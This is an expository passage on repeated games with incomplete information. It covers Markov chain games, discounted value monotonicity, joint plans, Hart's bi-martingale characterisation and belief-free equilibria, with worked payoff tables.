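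These results concern expected averages, which player 2's guarantees also bound. The realised average can be far from the target. For example, a player who must quit at once and can choose a payoff of −1 or 1 can reach an expected payoff of 0 by tossing a coin, but the actual payoff will still be −1 or 1.

### A state that moves

In *The value of Markov chain games with lack of information on one side*, Renault lets the state change between stages according to a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one. The players cannot influence the chain. Both know its transition matrix Q, but only player 1 sees the current state at the start of each stage.

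A changing state can help player 1, because what player 2 learns about it goes out of date. The diagonal game with an even prior is an example.

| Probability that the state stays the same | Long-run value |
|---|---|
| 0 (the states alternate) | 1/4 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2/3 | 2/5 |
| 1 (the state is fixed) | 1/4 |

If each new state is an independent coin toss, player 1 can play the row that fits the state at every stage without revealing anything about later states, so each stage is a separate one-stage game worth 1/2. If the states alternate, player 2 can work out all the others from any one of them, so player 1 has to be as careful about revealing the state as in the original game.

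Using the state and revealing something of lasting use are therefore no longer the same thing, and Renault redefines non-revealing play accordingly. If player 1 stopped using the state, player 2's belief about it would settle into a repeating cycle of some length L. The vector pB determines this cycle, where p is the prior and B is the limit of the matrices Q^(nL) as n grows. A strategy of player 1 is non-revealing if the rows never change what player 2 should expect this cycle to be. Let w(p) be the long-run value when player 1 may use only non-revealing strategies. Renault proves that the game has a uniform value, equal to

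cav w(pB).

Here w replaces u, and pB replaces the prior. If the state never changes, B leaves p unchanged and non-revealing play means ignoring the state, so the formula reduces to cav u(p).

In one of Renault's examples, the state either moves randomly between a and b or stays at c forever. Player 1 can repeatedly exploit the difference between a and b, because player 2's knowledge of which one holds goes out of date. Exploiting the difference between c and the other two gives player 2 lasting information, and the concavification governs the release of only this information.

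The formula is much harder to use than cav u, because w is the value of an infinite game rather than of a single payoff table. If the chain connects all the states and does not cycle, every prior leads to the same long-run belief. Every strategy is then non-revealing, so w is the unknown value of the original game. Marino, and independently Hörner, Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille, needed separate arguments to obtain the figure of 2/5 in the table. Renault described the same game with a staying probability of 3/4 as a challenge.

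Player 2 has an optimal strategy built from blocks. In block n, which lasts nL stages, player 2 plays an optimal strategy for a game of that length with prior pB, then forgets everything. Player 1 knows the current state when a new block begins, but as in the basic game, player 2's worst-case losses already allow for that. Every block length is a multiple of L, and the matrices Q^(nL) converge to B, so the state's distribution at the start of late blocks is close to pB.

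The form of the guarantee changes too. Within a block, player 2 has one bound for each possible starting state. Over many blocks, these bounds average out across the states the chain keeps visiting. In the long run, player 2 has one bound for each group of connected states (or, if the group cycles, for each starting position in the cycle). In the example with states a, b and c, two bounds are enough. Renault proves that player 1 can come as close to the value as desired, but leaves open whether player 1 has an optimal strategy.

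Renault's proof gives no useful estimate of how quickly the finite values converge, and these values need not fall steadily as the game gets longer. Shaiderman (2025), in *On the Monotonicity and Rate of Convergence of the Markovian Persuasion Value*, proves results on both monotonicity and convergence rate for discounted games. If the prior π is invariant, meaning that the chain has distribution π at every stage, then the discounted value v_β(π) never rises as β increases, so player 1 gains nothing from greater patience.

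This holds because player 2 can forget the past at random, an idea that Shaiderman's proof also uses. Let β′ be larger than β. In the game with factor β′, player 2 follows an optimal strategy for the game with factor β, but after each stage forgets the history and restarts the strategy with probability 1 − β/β′. Play continues to the next stage without a restart with probability β/β′, and that stage has β′ times the weight of the present one, so each stretch between restarts is in effect discounted by exactly β. The state has distribution π at every restart, so player 2 loses at most v_β(π) on average in each stretch, and therefore in the whole game.

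Patience has the opposite effect if both players know the first state. Lehrer and Shaiderman showed that, for chains in which every state can be reached from every other, the π-weighted average of the values from known first states never falls as β increases. In the diagonal game with a staying probability of 2/3, the discounted value with an even prior falls from 1/2 to 2/5 as β goes from 0 to 1, while the value from a known first state rises from 0 to 2/5.

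The limit lies between these two quantities, and Shaiderman bounds the gap by estimating how quickly the chain forgets its starting point. For a chain that connects all the states and does not cycle, the discounted value is within order

(1 − β) log( 1/(1 − β) )

of its limit, compared with the known bound of order √(1 − β) for a fixed state. At β = 0.9999 the two expressions are about 0.001 and 0.01, ignoring constants. Nobody has shown whether the new bound is the best possible. *The value of Markov Chain Games with incomplete information on both sides* (2012) combines moving states with private information for both players, and Shaiderman leaves open whether similar results on patience and speed hold there.

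## Punishing an informed player when interests are not opposed

In all the games so far, whatever player 1 gained, player 2 lost. Now suppose each state k has two tables, A^k with player 1's payoffs and B^k with player 2's. Both players may then gain from an agreement, as when two firms share a market, but nobody outside the game enforces it, so each player must be able to make the other regret breaking it.

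If both players know the state, they can sustain any pattern of play that gives each of them at least the payoff the opponent could hold them down to. This is the classic folk theorem. If one player departs from the pattern, the other punishes them for the rest of the game. Neither player can then gain by changing strategy alone, so their strategies form an equilibrium.

When only player 1 knows the state, player 2 can still see that player 1 has broken the agreement, but doesn't know which columns would hurt player 1 most.

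### A threat that works in every state

Let φ be a vector with one payoff for player 1 in each state. While punishing, player 2 ignores the tables B^k, so player 2 can enforce φ if it is a guarantee vector in the earlier zero-sum game with A^k in place of G^k. Let u(q) now be the value of the average table A(q) = Σ_k q_k A^k. By the orthant theorem, player 2 can enforce φ exactly when

φ·q ≥ u(q) for every probability vector q.

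Hart calls such a vector individually rational for player 1. Player 1's payoff vector φ meets this condition in every equilibrium. Player 1 cannot earn more than φ_k in state k against player 2's equilibrium strategy, so that strategy enforces φ.

If player 2 knew the state, player 2 could hold player 1 to the value of the table A^k in each state k. An uninformed player 2 can enforce the vector of these values only if u never exceeds the linear interpolation of its values at the priors that put all weight on one state, and this condition rarely holds. In the diagonal game, both values are 0, but an enforceable vector must lie on or above the frontier √φ_a + √φ_b = 1. Along this frontier, player 2 can threaten player 1 with a lower payoff in one state only by conceding a higher payoff in the other.

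Player 1's threat against player 2 is simpler, because player 1 knows the state and player 2 cares only about the expected payoff. Let v(q) be the value to player 2 of the average table B(q), and let vex v be the largest convex function that is nowhere above v. By the cav u theorem with the signs reversed, player 1 can hold player 2's expected payoff at belief p down to vex v(p) but no lower.

### Joint plans

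Aumann, Maschler and Stearns introduced joint plans, the simplest agreements for this setting, in 1968. Player 1 sends one message about the state, and the players then follow a pattern of play that depends on the message. The plan specifies the probability of each message s in each state and, for each message, a list γ_s of the frequencies with which the players use each cell of the table.

Write A^k(γ_s) for player 1's average payoff from the pattern γ_s in state k, and φ_k for the highest such payoff over all messages. Let p_s be player 2's belief after message s. Renault gives three conditions for the plan to be an equilibrium:

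1. After every message s, player 2's expected payoff from the pattern is at least vex v(p_s).
2. In every state k, each message that player 1 might send gives player 1 exactly φ_k.
3. φ·q ≥ u(q) for every q.

The second condition makes player 1 willing to choose messages with the prescribed probabilities, since no message gives a higher payoff than the ones the plan uses. The first and third conditions make the threats strong enough to deter deviations from the plan.

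Player 1 sends the message through the choice of rows in the first few stages, which do not affect a long-run average. The players then follow a fixed sequence of cells with the agreed frequencies. If player 2 leaves the sequence, player 1 switches to an optimal strategy for holding down player 2's payoff. If player 1 leaves it, or if the opening rows do not form a valid message, player 2 switches to the excess-weight rule with φ as the target.

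Player 2 uses the same φ after every message, even one that seems to reveal the state. Player 1 could have sent that message in any state, intending to break the agreement afterwards, so the threat must still deter Player 1 in the states that the message supposedly ruled out.

### An agreement in the diagonal game

Let player 1's payoffs be those of the diagonal game with an even prior, and let player 2's payoffs be the same in both states.

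| Cell | Player 1 in state a | Player 1 in state b | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top, Left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Top, Right | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Bottom, Left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom, Right | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Player 2 likes the cell (Top, Right) best. If both players knew the state, they could play this cell forever, because player 2 could hold player 1 to 0 after a deviation. But the third condition fails with φ = (0, 0), because player 1 can guarantee an average of 1/4 across the two states by tossing a coin.

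If the players use no message, their pattern of play must give player 1 an enforceable vector, and the best one for player 2 is (1/4, 1/4). To reach it, they play (Top, Left) in a quarter of the stages, (Bottom, Right) in another quarter, and (Top, Right) in the remaining half. Player 2 then gets 3/2.

Player 2 does better if player 1 first signals the state by playing Top in state a and Bottom in state b. The players then use (Top, Left) after Top, or (Bottom, Right) after Bottom, in a quarter of the stages, and (Top, Right) in the rest. Player 1 still gets 1/4 in each state, but player 2 now gets 1/4 + 3/2 = 7/4, because in a quarter of the stages (Top, Right) replaces the cell that would give player 1 a payoff only in the other state.

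All three conditions hold. Player 2 can guarantee a payoff of 1 by playing Right, but no more, because player 1 can hold player 2 to 1 by playing Bottom. A false message would give player 1 a pattern worth 0. Finally, (1/4, 1/4) is barely enforceable.

After an opening Top, player 2 believes that the state is a, where playing Right forever would hold player 1 to 0. But if that were the threat, player 1 would open with Top in state b, break the agreement, and then play Bottom against Right forever, earning 1 per stage. The threat of (1/4, 1/4) removes this incentive.

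No equilibrium gives player 2 more than 7/4 here, because the two players' payoffs add up to at most 2 in every cell and state, and player 1 can always secure an expected 1/4 by tossing the coin. For a general prior p, the upper bound is 2 − p(1 − p), and the players reach it by the same kind of plan with φ = ((1 − p)², p²).

Player 2's payoffs do not depend on the state, so this is a game with "known own payoffs." Pei presents Shalev's 1994 theorem, which covers all such games. Every equilibrium payoff comes from a plan in which player 1 announces the state at once, so one can describe all these payoffs with linear inequalities.

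### Hart's characterisation of all equilibria

When player 2's payoffs depend on the state, one message may not be enough. *Nonzero-Sum Two-Person Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Hart, 1985) characterises every equilibrium payoff of the long-run game. The players may communicate many times, in two ways, before they settle on a pattern of play that reveals nothing more.

Player 1 can signal by choosing a row that depends on the state. The players can also use a jointly controlled lottery to choose at random between two agreements, even if they disagree about which is better. Each player picks one of two actions with equal probability. If the picks match, they adopt one agreement, and otherwise the other. As long as one player randomises evenly, the other cannot change the odds. Hart compares this to the children's game of showing one or two fingers, and notes that it is safer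 than tossing a coin that one player may know to be counterfeit.

Hart tracks player 1's vector of expected future payoffs φ, player 2's expected future payoff ψ, and the belief p through these exchanges. The current value of each is the expected value at the next step. A signal changes p but must leave φ unchanged, since otherwise player 1 would send only the messages with the better continuation. A lottery can change φ but leaves p unchanged, because neither player's action depends on the state. A martingale in which either φ or p stays fixed at each step is called a bi-martingale. Hart proves that (φ, ψ) is an equilibrium payoff at prior p exactly when a bi-martingale starts at (φ, ψ, p) and converges to payoffs of non-revealing equilibria.

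The condition φ·q ≥ u(q) is linear in φ, so if it holds for every vector the players might eventually settle on, it also holds for the averages of those vectors at all earlier steps. Player 2 can therefore punish a deviation by player 1 at any step, using the current φ as the target.

The process may have no fixed maximum length. Renault illustrates this with a geometric example by Aumann and Hart, known as the four frogs. A point in a square moves horizontally or vertically at each step. With probability 1/2 it lands on one of four final points, and otherwise it moves to the next corner of a small inner square. It eventually stops with probability one, but no process of bounded length can reach the final points from the same start.

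Hart shows that even with a single round of signalling, a joint plan may need |K| + 1 messages, one more than the number of states, and gives a two-state game in which some equilibrium payoffs require three. The extra message is unnecessary if no other joint-plan equilibrium would make one player better off without making the other worse off.

### Whether an agreement always exists

The characterisation leaves open whether an equilibrium exists. Sorin proved existence for two states in *Some results on the existence of Nash equilibria for non-zero sum games* (1983), and Simon, Spież and Toruńczyk extended the result to any finite number of states in 1995. In both cases the equilibrium is a joint plan.

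The difficulty is finding one φ that works after every message. For any belief r and any single q, some pattern gives player 2 at least vex v(r) and gives player 1 a payoff vector φ with φ·q ≥ u(q), but the pattern may depend on q. The proof involves finding several beliefs that average to the prior and can share one enforceable vector. In a state k that a message rules out, the pattern played after that message may give player 1 less than φ_k, but not more.

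With two states the beliefs lie on a line, and the geometric step reduces to a simple argument about connected intervals. With more states, Simon, Spież and Toruńczyk needed a new relative of the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, by which a continuous map from a sphere to a plane takes the same value at some pair of opposite points. In their version, a set-valued map has a value in common at some points surrounding the prior. *Existence of Equilibria in Certain Games* (Toruńczyk, 2002) describes later work that used a simpler topological property of this map to cover a much wider class of games.

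These are uniform equilibria, so the same strategies work for all sufficiently long horizons. *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* uses such equilibria to obtain others that tolerate small errors in the players' time preferences. Near any given preferences, one pair of strategies remains approximately an equilibrium and the payoffs barely change.

### Equilibria that do not depend on beliefs

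In a joint plan, player 2 may accept a pattern only because of a particular belief about the state. Hörner and Lovo (2009), in *Belief-Free Equilibria in Games with Incomplete Information*, study discounted games and instead require each player's strategy to be a best reply after every history, whatever that player believes about the state. The players then need neither a common prior nor Bayes' rule.

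With one informed player, player 1's payoffs must again satisfy φ·q ≥ u(q) for every q. In each state k, player 2's payoff must be at least the value of B^k, instead of at least vex v(p) on average. Player 1 must also have no reason to imitate the play meant for another state. Hörner and Lovo prove that sufficiently patient players can reach any payoffs strictly inside the set these conditions define.

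The margin matters because Blackwell's theorem concerns undiscounted averages, and punishment is slightly less effective with discounting. In the example above, (1/4, 1/4) leaves no margin, but patient players can sustain 0.3 for player 1 and 1.69 for player 2 in each state.

Player 2 must also be willing to punish, even though punishing may lower player 2's own payoff. In Hörner and Lovo's construction, the punishment lasts a limited number of stages, and the players then return to an agreement that gives player 2 slightly more as a reward for punishing. The reward varies with the history so that player 2 is indifferent among the columns that the punishment strategy mixes.

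Belief-free equilibria do not always exist. Hörner and Lovo give this example, with player 1's payoff first in each cell:

| | Left, state a | Right, state a | Left, state b | Right, state b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 10, −4 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Bottom | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 10, −4 |

If player 2 knew the state, they could secure a positive payoff, so the players can use the cell where player 2 loses 4 in at most a fifth of the stages. That limits player 1 to 10/5 + 4/5 = 14/5 in each state. But player 1 can earn an average of 3 across the two states by tossing a fair coin to choose between the rows, so no strategy of player 2 can hold player 1 to 14/5 in both states.

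With an even prior, the undiscounted game still has an equilibrium. The players use each of the four cells in a quarter of the stages, which gives player 1 the enforceable vector (3, 3) and player 2 a payoff of −1/2. Player 2 accepts this because −1/2 is the most it can secure with an even belief. If player 2 became sure of either state, it could secure 1/6 and would abandon the agreement.

The conflict cannot arise when each player knows their own payoffs and only one player is informed, because player 2 can secure the minimum without knowing the state. Hörner and Lovo show that in this case some payoffs always satisfy the conditions, although the set of such payoffs may have no interior.

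Hörner, Lovo and Tomala (2009), in *Belief-free Equilibria in Games with Incomplete Information*, extend the analysis to more than two players. Two informed players may then report different states, so everyone knows that someone lied but not who. Equilibrium therefore requires a pattern of play that punishes every suspect at once, giving each no more than their equilibrium payoff in any state that would be possible if they were the liar. Pahl considers a case without this problem, in which one informed player plays a separate game with each of two uninformed players. If the informed player departs from the agreement in either game, both opponents see it and switch to an approachability strategy.
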